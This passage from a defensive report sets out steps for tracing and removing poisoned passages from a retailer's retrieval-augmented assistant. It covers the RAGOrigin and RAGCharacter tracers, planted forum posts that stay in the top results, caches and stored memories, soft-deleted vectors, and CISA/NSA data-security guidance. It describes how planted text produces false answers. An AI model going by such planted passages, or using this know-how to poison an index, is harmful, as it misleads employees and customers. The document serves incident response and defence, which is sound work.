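The first step requires the system to have logged the passages when it answered. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) lists document identifiers, chunk boundaries and the exact text in the prompt among the things to keep. RAGOrigin still worked when its developers added ten relevant texts per question after the wrong answer, but that test doesn't cover an attacker who deletes the planted passage after it has caused the wrong answer. The log will contain private emails, so it needs the same access limits as the emails.

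The second step needs to examine more than the passages the model read. If staff deleted only five of the eight forum posts, the remaining three would be in the next top five, and three planted passages out of five are usually enough to produce the false answer. A version of RAGOrigin that examined only the top five missed 48% of the black-box PoisonedRAG passages. All five were often planted, but K-means still split them into two groups.

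Staff must also decide how much text to remove. Deleting a whole chunk can remove useful information, but a planted sentence left behind may work again if the chunking changes or someone asks a slightly different question. Cui and Liu's system, RAGCharacter, looks for the responsible words by masking parts of the logged passages and having the model answer again. Staff could then correct the sentence about 90 days and keep the rest of the page. They should also correct or block the original source before the next crawl.

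Neither tracer covers the fourth step, because both search only the knowledge database. A cache may return the old answer to the next employee, and a memory saved in one conversation may affect later ones. The retailer can use its logs to find everyone who received the false answer and clear whatever the assistant stored for them.

Deleting an entry doesn't always remove its vector from the index. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which an attacker could partly reconstruct the text of soft-deleted entries until the operator rebuilt the index. That study concerned private data and didn't test whether a planted passage could reappear in answers. If staff edit a passage without computing a new vector, the retriever will still match questions against the old wording.

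The last step should include the reported question, rewordings of it and every other question for which the log shows a planted passage. RAGForensics uses a similar check to separate attacks from ordinary errors. If the wrong answer persists after the flagged passages are removed, its developers conclude that no attack caused it. An uncleared cache would also keep returning the wrong answer, so the fourth step has to come before this test.

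### Official guidance

In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and international partners released guidance on data for AI systems. According to CISA's *AI Data Security*, the guidance covers data used to train and operate AI systems, which would include an index. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure among the guidance's intended readers.

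Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*, a British summary of the NSA's guidance on AI data security, lists ten actions. The first is to use authoritative sources where possible and keep a cryptographically signed database of provenance. The next two are to check data with hashes during storage and transport and to authenticate revisions with digital signatures. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the three areas of risk the guidance covers: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift.

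Hashes have been tested in practice on image datasets, where their main drawback was the loss of many harmless images. Signatures and provenance records seem to have been tested much less than filters against planted passages. In their survey, Kumar and Sahaym found no published defence that updates a source's trust through a defined feedback channel. The tracers' reported results are impressive, but most come from the tracers' own developers.

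Schneider notes in *RAG security* that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, includes weaknesses in vectors and embeddings in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language model applications. These weaknesses include the recovery of original text from stolen vectors. Schneider recommends controls at ingestion, retrieval and generation, and advises treating every document like code. For the retailer's wiki, this would mean having a second person approve a policy change before it enters the index.

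The joint guidance fits the public dataset best, because a dataset has versions that its maintainers can sign and the retailer can compare. It fits the customer forum less well, because a customer's false post about returns can still have a correct hash, an accurate provenance record and a valid signature from the forum.
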